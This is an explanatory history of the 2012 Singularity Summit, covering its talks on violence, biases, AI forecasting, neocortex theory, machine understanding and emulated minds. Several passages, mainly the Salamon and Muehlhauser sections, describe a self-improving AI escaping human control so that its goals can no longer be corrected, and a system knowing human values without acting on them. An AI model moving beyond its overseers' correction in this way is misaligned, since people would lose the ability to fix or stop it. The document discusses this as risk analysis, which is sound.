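# The Singularity Summit of 2012, the last one run by the Singularity Institute

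## The institute, its yearly conference and the 2012 programme

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, ran it from 2006 to 2012. The seventh Summit took place in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012 and was the institute's last. The institute sold the conference that December and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

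### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The conference took its name from an idea in a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge expected people to create intelligence greater than their own, and called that event a singularity because nobody living before it could foresee what would come after. He described it in the essay, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge traced the metaphor to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stan Ulam recorded a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

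Journalists often left foresight out of the definition. *Vernor Vinge and Temple Grandin to speak at Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), io9's preview of the event, defines the singularity simply as the hypothetical creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The difference matters because detailed forecasts of life after the singularity make sense only under this looser definition.

An intelligence explosion is a process that could take machines from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. Suppose people build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing AI. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) explained that such a machine would spread by building cleverer successors, not by copying itself. The argument also assumes that each gain in ability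 outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise progress continues, perhaps for a long time, without an explosion.

The institute itself was concerned with how an intelligence explosion would affect people. At the 2009 Summit Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, made four claims: intelligence can radically transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and a controlled one could save us. Sceptics tended to focus on other ideas. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* treated belief in the singularity as a religion that promised eternal life through uploading one's mind into a computer. That criticism applies to the hope of immortality, which many Summit-goers did hold, but it doesn't address Salamon's claim that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone.

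### The institute and its purpose

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Yudkowsky was 20. The founders wrote on the institute's tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for people. They planned to build this AI themselves, and in 2001 they launched a programming language, Flare, to help, but cancelled it in 2003.

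The institute's June press release for the Summit, RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012), gave its founding aims as raising awareness of the "promise and peril" of advanced AI and developing a mathematical theory of safe AI. Those aims fit the institute of 2012 much better than the one founded in 2000. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the official mission slowly moved in the same direction. From 2007 the mission included "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can, and fostering a community of researchers. In 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

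A conference suited the community-building part of that mission. Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, moved the institute from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and brought in PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel as a donor. Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 that winter and joined the board of advisors in February 2006, three months before the first Summit. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel said at a 2009 panel that when he learned of the singularity, it had seemed natural to get on board and "save the world".

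### Seven Summits

The institute founded the conference with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. It held the event in the Bay Area for three years and then alternated between New York and San Francisco. The dates below come from Timelines and the speakers from *Singularity Summit*, the archive page on MIRI's website.

| Year | Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
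| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford University | Nick Bostrom, philosopher; Douglas Hofstadter, author and scientist |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | San Francisco Bay Area | Rodney Brooks, roboticist; Peter Norvig, AI researcher |
| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose | Vernor Vinge; Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York | David Chalmers, philosopher; Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher |
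| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, AI researchers |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | Stephen Wolfram, creator of Mathematica; David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, psychologists |

The 2010 line-up looks the most striking now, because two of its speakers, Hassabis and Legg, co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind that year. Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a route to AGI, and Legg on how to measure intelligence in any kind of agent.

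The archive lists seven Summits, so the 2012 event was the seventh, and the conference was first held outside the West Coast in 2009. The phrase "sixth year of bi-coastal annual conferences" in the June 2012 press release is therefore wrong about both the number of conferences and their locations.

### San Francisco, October 2012

The venue was the Nob Hill Masonic Center, and a two-day pass cost $795, according to a press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Amy Willey Labenz was the Summits' executive producer from 2010. She had joined the institute as an intern in 2009 and uncovered a theft of about $119,000 from it.

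Attendance is uncertain. The figure of "over 800" often given for the 2012 Summit is a forecast from the June press release, four months before the event, and the archive page uses the same number for Summits in general. Hamdan Azhar, who covered the event in Mic's *Human Immortality*, wrote of "several hundred" futurists, and the report on the Lifeboat site gives "hundreds". Both are compatible with 800, but the eyewitness evidence supports nothing more precise than "several hundred".

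Azhar found the crowd heavily male and mostly white, aged 20 to 40 and technically trained, along with some bloggers, journalists and life coaches. The other reporter noticed engineers from Google and IBM, hedge-fund analysts and defence contractors. Much of the event happened outside the hall. In Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), Razib Khan, a genetics blogger with a press pass, described people who went to no talks and spent the weekend in the lobby. One newcomer with a business involving Bitcoin was disappointed that Kurzweil had never heard of it. Khan advised this person to watch the exits when Kurzweil spoke, and many volunteers and guests of honour did walk out. They had heard the talk before, and not all of them agreed with it.

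### What was on the programme

The publicity announced two themes, "Minds and Machines" and "Emerging Technologies and Science", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012). Michael Anissimov, one of the organisers, told io9 that they had made an extra effort to find speakers from many disciplines. The archive lists opening remarks by Nathan Labenz and 16 sessions, whose speakers did come from many disciplines. The economist Tyler Cowen and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun were both "confirmed" in June, but neither is on that list.

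Seven of the 16 were plainly about AI or minds in machines:

- Luke Muehlhauser, *The Singularity, Promise and Peril*
- Ray Kurzweil, *How to Create a Mind*
- Melanie Mitchell, *AI and the Barrier of Meaning*
- Robin Hanson, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*
- Stuart Armstrong, *How We're Predicting AI*
- Vernor Vinge, *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*
- Peter Norvig, *Channeling the Flood of Data*

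Jaan Tallinn's *Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics*, a cartoon story about the metaphysics of the singularity, brings the total to eight if it is included. Four more sessions were about human thought and behaviour (Temple Grandin, Julia Galef, Pinker and Kahneman), and three were about biology and health (Linda Avey, Carl Zimmer and John Wilbanks). The last session was a set of short talks by young people on unrelated projects.

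Only Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had the dangers of AI as a declared main subject. Vinge's title suggests that his talk was about them too, but even two talks would be few for an organisation whose mission was by then safe AI. The archive records Yudkowsky on stage at five of the first six Summits, most recently in 2011 with a talk on open problems in friendly AI, but not in 2012. Khan enjoyed the weekend but thought that several of the talks, including Pinker's, were only "tangentially related" to the singularity.

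### Ways of thinking, genomes, viruses and data

Grandin, a professor of animal science who is autistic, spoke about the different ways people think. In *Temple Grandin on a New Approach for Thinking About Thinking*, an essay for Smithsonian magazine, Grandin describes thinking in photo-realistic pictures and finding algebra impossible. According to xandeloras' *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), a blog post summarising each session, Grandin said that the people who run a system can be the last to see its most obvious flaw, and gave the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 as an example. Azhar also heard Grandin urge Silicon Valley to look for "quirky, talented kids in Kansas".

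In *Personal Genomics*, Avey (2012) talked with a moderator about 23andMe, the genetic-testing company that Avey co-founded and left in 2009. The company had more than 150,000 customers, many of whom added details about themselves for research. Avey was open about carrying APOE-4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but said that both grandmothers had lived to 100 without signs of the disease, and offered this as evidence of how little a single gene determines. Avey thought that genetic data and privacy would always be in tension, and that American law protected people against discrimination by health insurers, though with "a lot of holes". Avey said 23andMe was on "a great path", but the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Avey's new company, Curious, was meant to let people pool data on sleep, food or migraines and test their own theories about their health.

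Wilbanks, who campaigned for the open sharing of scientific data, approached the same subject from a legal perspective. Shops and car insurers already predicted people's behaviour well because they had continuous records of very many customers, while medicine had records of occasional visits to a doctor, often on paper. Wilbanks (2012) argued in *Your Health, Your Data, Your Choices* that turning those records into electronic files would improve the wrong thing, much as engineers once built ever larger ear horns to listen for aircraft when they needed radar. Wilbanks also described a man in Oakland whose pacemaker manufacturer refused to give him the data from his device.

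The remedy had three parts. Companies should admit that removing names does not make health data anonymous. They should give people usable copies of their data. Patients should be able to consent once, in plain language, to donate their data to any study, as people do with organs. Wilbanks had tried the second part on himself. After he posted his genotype online, an automatic annotation on another site showed a risk of high blood pressure that he had not known about. Khan agreed with nearly all of this and expected it to take ten years.

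Seven years before the Covid-19 pandemic began, the science writer Zimmer (2012) covered in *Our Viral Future* how deadly new outbreaks may emerge and how people might use viruses in technology and medicine. He put the number of viruses on Earth at a one followed by 31 zeros.

Norvig, director of research at Google, showed a system that had sorted images from YouTube videos into kinds of object without direction from its programmers. The xandeloras post describes this demonstration, while the report on the Lifeboat site highlights a passage on probabilistic first-order logic, a way of attaching probabilities to statements about objects and their relations. The YouTube system has proved more relevant than the logic. Norvig's talk had no forecast in its title, but it came closer than most to the method that mattered, because today's language models also get most of their ability by learning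 from huge amounts of unlabelled data.

### The Thiel Fellows

The Thiel Fellowship gave people under 20 a grant of $100,000 over two years to leave college and work on their own projects. Four fellows gave short talks, which are transcribed in *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012). Noor Siddiqui wanted to speed up innovation by involving the four billion people who earned less than $3,000 a year. Laura Deming, who was 18, called ageing a disease that kills 150,000 people a day. Deming said treatments that worked in animals remained in laboratories because investors preferred companies with drugs already in late trials. Khan admired the talk more than almost any other but would not have bet on its success.

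Jimmy Koppel disputed the common complaint that software engineering improves only linearly while everything else grows exponentially. He cited a researcher who had used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a program and keeps the variants that work best. It repaired more than half of a month's bugs in a group of open-source projects for a few hundred dollars of computing. Koppel expected such tools to build on one another in a "massive positive feedback loop". Computers later wrote and repaired a great deal of software, but mainly through language models, which were not among Koppel's examples.

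The fourth fellow was Chris Olah, then a director of the Toronto workshop Hacklab who wrote software for 3D printing. This is the same Chris Olah who later became known for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. His subject in 2012 was a piece of mathematics. An ordinary derivative measures how much a quantity is *adding* at a given moment, which is awkward for anything that grows exponentially, because the answer keeps rising even when nothing about the growth has changed. The multiplicative derivative measures the factor by which the quantity is growing:

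$$f^{*}(t) = e^{f'(t)/f(t)}$$

For bacteria that double every hour, the multiplicative derivative is always 2, however many bacteria there are. Olah then imagined a radiator near the dish that makes the bacteria breed faster at some hours than at others. The population curve becomes hard to describe, but the multiplicative derivative just rises and falls. Olah thought technological trends behaved like this, with growth slowing as one technology reaches its limits and speeding up as another takes over. He added that the notation gives no new power to predict anything. Azhar's article begins with four remarks from the Summit, and the third, "An exponential function is a multiplicative derivative", misstates what Olah said. A function with a *constant* multiplicative derivative is exponential.

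### Recordings and transcripts

The record of the 2012 Summit is unusually full. MIRI's archive page links to audio of the opening remarks and all 16 sessions, and to transcripts of everything except the opening remarks. The transcripts are Google Docs, most of them with titles like "Summit 2012 - John Wilbanks", and they list their transcribers, including Ethan Dickinson and Jeremy Miller. They mark inaudible words and omit the slides, apart from an occasional description. Zimmer posted a video of his talk on his blog from FORA.tv, a site for recorded lectures, and the Summit had opened a YouTube account, SingularitySummits, in October 2011.

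## Talks on human judgement and on predicting AI: Pinker, Galef, Kahneman and Armstrong

Pinker, Galef and Kahneman spoke about people. Stuart Armstrong's talk was on AI, but most of it was about the people who predict when AI will arrive. Kahneman and Armstrong both discussed forecasting and gave the audience strong reasons to doubt any predicted date for the singularity.

### Pinker on the decline of violence

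Steven Pinker argued that violence has fallen over thousands of years, the thesis of his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. According to Renee Blodgett, a blogger in the audience, he compared life before and after the rise of states and gave literacy a large part in explaining the decline. Pinker had given much the same talk before. His main numbers appear in *A History of Violence* (2011), a lecture with the same title as his Summit talk, and in a San Francisco talk five days before the Summit, which Stewart Brand summarised (2012) for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking.

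Pinker used 20 archaeological samples of people who lived without a state, in which violence accounted for about 15 per cent of deaths on average. For the whole world in the 20th century, counting wars, genocides and man-made famines, the figure was about 3 per cent, and for the first decade of the 21st it was about 0.03 per cent. In records of 27 more recent stateless societies, war killed about 524 of every 100,000 people a year, compared with roughly 140 in 20th-century Germany, even with two world wars. Murder has also fallen, and an Englishman is now about one-fiftieth as likely to be murdered as he was in the Middle Ages.

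Pinker's explanation began with self-interest. Rulers suppressed feuds because they lost tax revenue when their subjects killed each other, and people could gain more by trading with their neighbours than by plundering them. Cruel punishments mostly ended later, in the 18th century. Pinker doubted wealth was the reason, because English incomes hardly grew until the 19th century. But printing had become far cheaper by 1700, and he thought reading weakened superstition and got people used to considering other people's points of view.

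The most serious statistical objection is that the world has been lucky since 1945. Pinker himself noted that the damage done by wars follows a power law, with a few enormous wars causing a large share of all the deaths. Deaths from war can therefore stay low for decades and then jump, so 67 quiet years are weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Pinker replied in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* that the century's violence may have reflected a run of terrible luck, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for most of its deaths from war and genocide. He added that both sides in the Cuban Missile Crisis tried desperately to find a way out.

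The point about the three dictators doesn't help Pinker much, because if three men can account for most of a century's killing, the totals do depend on rare events, which was the objection. He also accepted that nobody knows how to weigh a fall in actual deaths against the hypothetical deaths in a nuclear war. The fall in murder is stronger evidence, because that figure is made up of a great many separate killings.

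Brand's summary of the San Francisco talk listed things that had not happened since 1945, including a developed country expanding its borders by conquest. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Pinker's 2011 statement that the decline was "not guaranteed to continue" was more careful than Brand's description of the trend as "so solid we can count on it", and has held up better.

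Neither Blodgett's account nor Brand's summary mentions AI. A falling death rate is poor evidence about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, the kind that worried the Singularity Institute.

### Galef on rationality

Julia Galef, president of the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), spoke on the first day. She showed a still from the film *Blade Runner* of Roy, an artificial human, sitting bloodstained and holding a white dove. Roy is about to die because his makers gave him a short life. According to the report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Galef said the scene is moving because Roy knows this and still feels that his life has meaning. She thought people had been in Roy's position for about a century, since they learned from science that they are "survival machines" built by DNA to copy itself.

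The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives the argument that went with the picture. People evolved quick rules of judgement that suited their ancestors' world but often fail in modern life. These rules also evolved to spread genes, rather than to make people happy or help them get what they want. People should therefore train themselves to reason in ways that serve their own aims, and Galef thought a better future depended on clever people doing so. Ethan Dickinson, who transcribed many of the Summit talks, told the institute that Galef's had brought him to tears.

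Galef's starting point is widely accepted, but her conclusion holds only if the training works. Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors in reasoning, was not encouraging on that point.

### Kahneman on intuition and forecasting

Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how people make decisions, opened the second day by Skype from New York. The organisers switched off the building's WiFi for the call. In his session, *Q&A* (2012), a moderator asked him questions, many of them from the audience.

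Kahneman described the mind with a metaphor of two systems. System 1 is associative memory, which produces impressions and feelings quickly and without effort. System 2 is deliberate reasoning, which can overrule System 1 but is lazy and often just finds reasons for what System 1 has already decided. His example was a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everybody first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then

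$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,$$

so the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman said that about half the students at Princeton, Harvard or MIT get this wrong. They can all do the sum, so he put the mistake down to laziness and not to a lack of ability.

The moderator asked whether this research had made Kahneman's own System 2 more alert. "Not at all," he said. He thought people could train self-control to some extent, but he had more hope for organisations, which can protect their pessimists and make it acceptable to disagree. These remarks give some reason to doubt Galef's project, although one man's experience of studying biases doesn't test a course designed to correct them.

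On forecasting, Kahneman said that the first thing to ask about an expert is whether the subject allows expertise at all. People learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right. Economic policies take years to have effects, and economists then argue about what caused what. Even stock-picking firms rarely check whether the stocks they rejected did better than the ones they bought, though they easily could.

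Kahneman had "grave doubts" about all long-term forecasts, which get hardly any feedback. He added that the main question was about the world rather than the mind, since cleverness won't help if the distant future is unpredictable in principle.

The moderator then asked which biases people should watch for when they think about the singularity. Kahneman picked out belief in scenarios. People judge a story about the future by how coherent it is and by whether they can think of another one. But a coherent story can easily be false, and people can fail to imagine other possible outcomes. He said that the singularity was particularly appealing because it looked inevitable, and that "inevitable things don't always happen". This warning applies equally to confident stories in which AI stalls, so it gives no reason to think that the singularity won't come.

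The last question was whether AI might help people to overcome their biases. Kahneman declined to guess and told a story about a logician who had taught him. Someone asked the logician when a computer would understand language. "Never," he said. "And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years." Kahneman was a student in the 1950s, so the 20 years ended in the 1970s. No computer could hold an ordinary conversation then, so the logician was right about "at least 20 years". Language models now hold such conversations every day, so "never" was wrong in any practical sense, though some philosophers still deny that the models understand language.

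### Armstrong's 95 predictions

Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012) began with two bad forecasts. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, expected something close to AGI from a few months' work. Nine years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had nearly reached its limit.

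Armstrong first asked how good AGI forecasts ought to be. He used work by the psychologist James Shanteau, according to which experts do well on tasks where they get feedback, agree with one another and can break the problem into parts. People who predict AGI get no feedback, since nobody has ever built one, and they disagree. They could break the problem into parts, but most don't. Armstrong therefore expected their forecasts to be poor before he looked at any.

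He then turned to 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for AGI. The details are in the paper behind the talk, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which Armstrong wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year an author gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some predictions were for AI a little below human level and others for AI far above it, but he left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of each. He had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years" himself, and he invited the audience to download the data and try their own readings.

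The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were after 2100. Armstrong used the data to test two popular explanations for why the forecasts were so bad.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years on their graph, about one in six would fall within a ten-year band by chance. The predictions showed little sign of clustering near the expected death, so the law failed.

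The other explanation is that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to be worth working on and late enough that nobody will hold them to the date. The predictions fit this explanation better. About a third of those that the paper attributed to experts (21 of 62) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did about a third of those attributed to non-experts (13 of 33). The 15 predictions whose date had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong concluded that there was no evidence that experts had any advantage, and told the audience that their own guess was "probably as good as an expert's, which is bad".

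The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks because it includes only 15 of them and excludes most long-range predictions, whose dates had not arrived by 2012.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong thought many forecasters had answered an easier question than the one they were asked. He separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people spend long enough on it, such as making the next Michael Bay blockbuster. Past films give a fair idea of how long that takes, delays included. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when it will come. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He asked whether anyone in the hall could guess when someone would solve it.

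Armstrong mainly criticised an argument he summed up as "Moore's law, hence AGI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. A forecaster works out when computers will match the brain in operations per second, or on some other measure, and predicts AGI for that year. Building such computers takes steady work and is fairly predictable. But the forecaster hasn't explained how to make a powerful enough computer intelligent, and that step may need insight.

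Armstrong thought the best timeline predictions were those for whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned brain and the subject of Robin Hanson's talk. The forecasters broke the task into parts and explained why they thought it needed only laborious work. But when his colleague Anders Sandberg ran simulations of three emulation scenarios, the possible dates covered the whole century. Armstrong argued that if the best forecasts were that uncertain, the others should be at least as uncertain. Asked for his own view, he gave an 80 per cent range of "something like 5 to 100 years". He stressed that the uncertainty ran in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow.

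Armstrong was more hopeful about what philosophers could say about AGI's behaviour, as long as they made their claims more modest. Dreyfus's claim that computers can't cope with ambiguity becomes reasonable and true if one adds "using 1965 AI approaches". Armstrong did the same with an idea he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The strong form is that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. He reduced this to the claim that many designs *could* behave dangerously in unexpected ways, so the programmers should have to convince moderate sceptics that theirs is safe. If they can't, he asked, "why are you going ahead?" That question doesn't depend on any date for AGI, so problems later found in the data don't affect it.

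### The error in the paper

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, reported a mistake in the paper in May 2016. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the published data didn't record who was an expert. It had eight categories for how each person had reached their prediction. One was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Armstrong and Sotala had read this category as a list of the experts. The data has 62 predictions marked "expert authority" and 33 not, which exactly matches the paper's split between experts and non-experts.

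The "non-experts" therefore included experts who had given an argument or a model. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but she thought the labels were too muddled to learn much about expertise from them.

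Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the author's field. He warned that the data were very sparse.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and half of the predictions by "others" put it more than 75 years away. These differences don't show who was right, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

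The error invalidates the finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, which was the main support for Armstrong's remark that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. It does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which never used the faulty column, or the overall share of predictions that put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is 34 out of 95 whoever counts as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there were still three other reasons to doubt expert timelines: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this one. That seems right. The institute's newsletter now carries a note that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error", which is too sweeping, because only the comparison of experts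 with non-experts depended on it.

### The talk in 2026

Armstrong's distinction between grind and insight is clearest when new ideas come only from people. If a company can get them by running more machines for longer, then when an insight arrives depends partly on the computing budget, which people can forecast. Armstrong and Sotala had noticed a limit to this in 2012. Nobody could list the insights that AGI still needed, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated and lacked only a proof.

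Much of the progress in AI since 2012 has come from training neural networks with far more computing power and data. Someone who extrapolated the growth of computing in 2012 would probably have been less surprised by the AI of 2026 than someone who ignored it. But the progress also required new methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, a date that no one could have predicted from chip speeds. Armstrong's criticism therefore still holds for anyone who goes straight from Moore's law to a year for AGI, though it isn't a good reason to think that computing power matters little, and he didn't offer it as one.

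Armstrong's own range was 2017 to 2112, most of which is still ahead. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but it is little help to anyone planning for a particular decade. The forecasters he teased for saying in 2012 that AGI was 15 to 25 years away were predicting 2027 to 2037, which is also still ahead.

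## Talks on machine minds: Kurzweil, Mitchell, Muehlhauser, Hanson, Tallinn and Vinge

Ray Kurzweil had named the kind of date that Armstrong distrusted. Three months after the Summit, an interviewer asked him how long it would take to build a working artificial brain. "On that question I've consistently said 2029," he answered. His reason, as O'Keefe reported in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), was that hardware and software were both improving exponentially. Unlike most of the forecasters Armstrong criticised, Kurzweil also had a theory of what the software would have to do.

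### Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex

Kurzweil's talk shared its title with his new book, *How to Create a Mind*. According to xandeloras, the talk covered the rise in health and wealth since 1800, and Kurzweil thought a combination of human and artificial intelligence would continue it. He set out the theory itself in the book and in the interview.

The neocortex makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain. Kurzweil described it as some 300 million copies of one module, each with about 100 neurons and all running the same algorithm. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, which then becomes a single element in a larger pattern. In reading, for example, some modules recognise the strokes of a letter, others combine letters into words, and others combine words into ideas.

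If the brain runs only one algorithm, engineers have only one to copy, and they can build more modules than fit in a skull. Kurzweil (2013) explained how such a machine would learn in *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from the book. It would master about one level of the hierarchy at a time, rereading the same documents for the next. Once one machine had learned a skill, every other machine could have it in seconds. He expected devices the size of blood cells to connect people's brains to this extra capacity in the 2030s.

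Kurzweil admitted that the idea of a single algorithm went against much of neuroscience. Today's neural networks give it some support, since similar training methods work for text, images and sound. But their designers didn't arrive at these methods by copying the neocortex, so their success is only weak evidence about whether he was right about the brain.

Kurzweil was wrong about which abilities would come last. He thought computers already beat people at logic, and that people's remaining advantage lay in being funny or "expressing love in a convincing way". The first popular chatbots wrote passable love letters while still getting sums wrong. His date of 2029 is still ahead, but it seems a much less eccentric guess in December 2026 than it did in 2012.

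### Mitchell and the barrier of meaning

Kurzweil admired Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and wrote that it had "mastered the knowledge" in hundreds of millions of web pages. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, doubted that Watson understood any of it. She proposed redefining the singularity as "the appearance of a machine that crosses the barrier of meaning".

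The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) explained the phrase as the belief that people really understand the situations they encounter, while machines do not.

Copycat, a program that Mitchell developed with Douglas Hofstadter, shows what she thought was missing. It solves puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to?" A program that always moves the last letter forward by one gives *iijjkl*. Most people prefer *iijjll*, because they see three pairs instead of six letters and change the last pair. The rule fails for *xyz* because no letter follows *z*. One elegant answer is *wyz*, which reverses the pattern and moves the first letter back by one. Mitchell wanted to give computers visual concepts that they could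 adapt to new cases in the same way.

The closest modern equivalent is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, put the best model above 96 per cent on the original test, at about $7 a puzzle. About a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had cost $4,500 a puzzle.

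*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) then made the test harder by replacing the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Newer models have done far better.

A high score doesn't prove that a model used the intended concept. Mitchell and colleagues investigated this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They gave three reasoning models and a group of people simple grid puzzles, each based on one idea, such as "inside and outside", and examined the rules the solvers used as well as their answers. When the models received the grids as text, the best were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often on shortcuts, which are features of the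 examples that give the right answer by accident.

In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vernor Vinge (2012) described inventors who finally do what the experts had called impossible, only to be told, "Yeah, but that's cheating." Mitchell's objection is similar, but it is better because it can be tested. A model that depends on a shortcut should fail when a new puzzle removes the coincidence that made the shortcut work. The best models now solve nearly all of the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Judging by scores alone, machines have overcome much of the barrier Mitchell described, though whether their concepts resemble ours is still an open question.

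### Muehlhauser's case for the institute

Luke Muehlhauser presented the Singularity Institute's own argument in a talk that MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised. He began by claiming that all technology comes from intelligence. He then adapted Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, replacing "technology" with "intelligence". On this view, a machine much cleverer than people could do things that nobody would think to guard against. The newsletter also put attendance at the Summit at "over 600", a more exact figure than the eyewitnesses gave.

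He then turned to people who believed that machines would never get that far. 33rd Square's *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012) quotes his warning that anyone who predicts what machines can't do will "end up on the wrong side of history". The ARC-AGI results show that this was good advice, though it doesn't follow that machines will gain every ability soon.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) gave the rest of the argument in a paper, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They considered an AI that improves itself until nobody can control it. After that point people could no longer correct its goals, so the programmers would have to get them right beforehand. But it is hard to specify what people want. A machine told to make everyone happy might drug them all, for instance, and each obvious repair leaves out something else that people care about. Muehlhauser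 and Helm recommended starting from ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

A lot depends on how suddenly the AI escapes control. If it improves slowly, developers can find and fix bad goals while systems are still too weak to be dangerous. The paper also assumed that developers would write goals out by hand, but they now train models on huge amounts of human writing, and these models can describe human values quite well. This makes specifying goals look easier than it did in 2012, but a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it, and developers still have no reliable way to check whether it is.

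### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what machine minds would do to society, leaving aside whether they were possible. He discussed whole-brain emulations, or ems. Making one would take very powerful computers, a detailed scan of a brain, and a good model of how each type of brain cell responds to signals. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said the em would behave as the original person did: "You talk to it, it talks back to you."

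He made three assumptions to keep the analysis simple:

- Nobody can open an em up. People can copy it or run it at another speed, but they can't merge two ems or extract only the musical part of one.
- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated, because economists predict best in that case. He didn't claim that this was how things ought to be.
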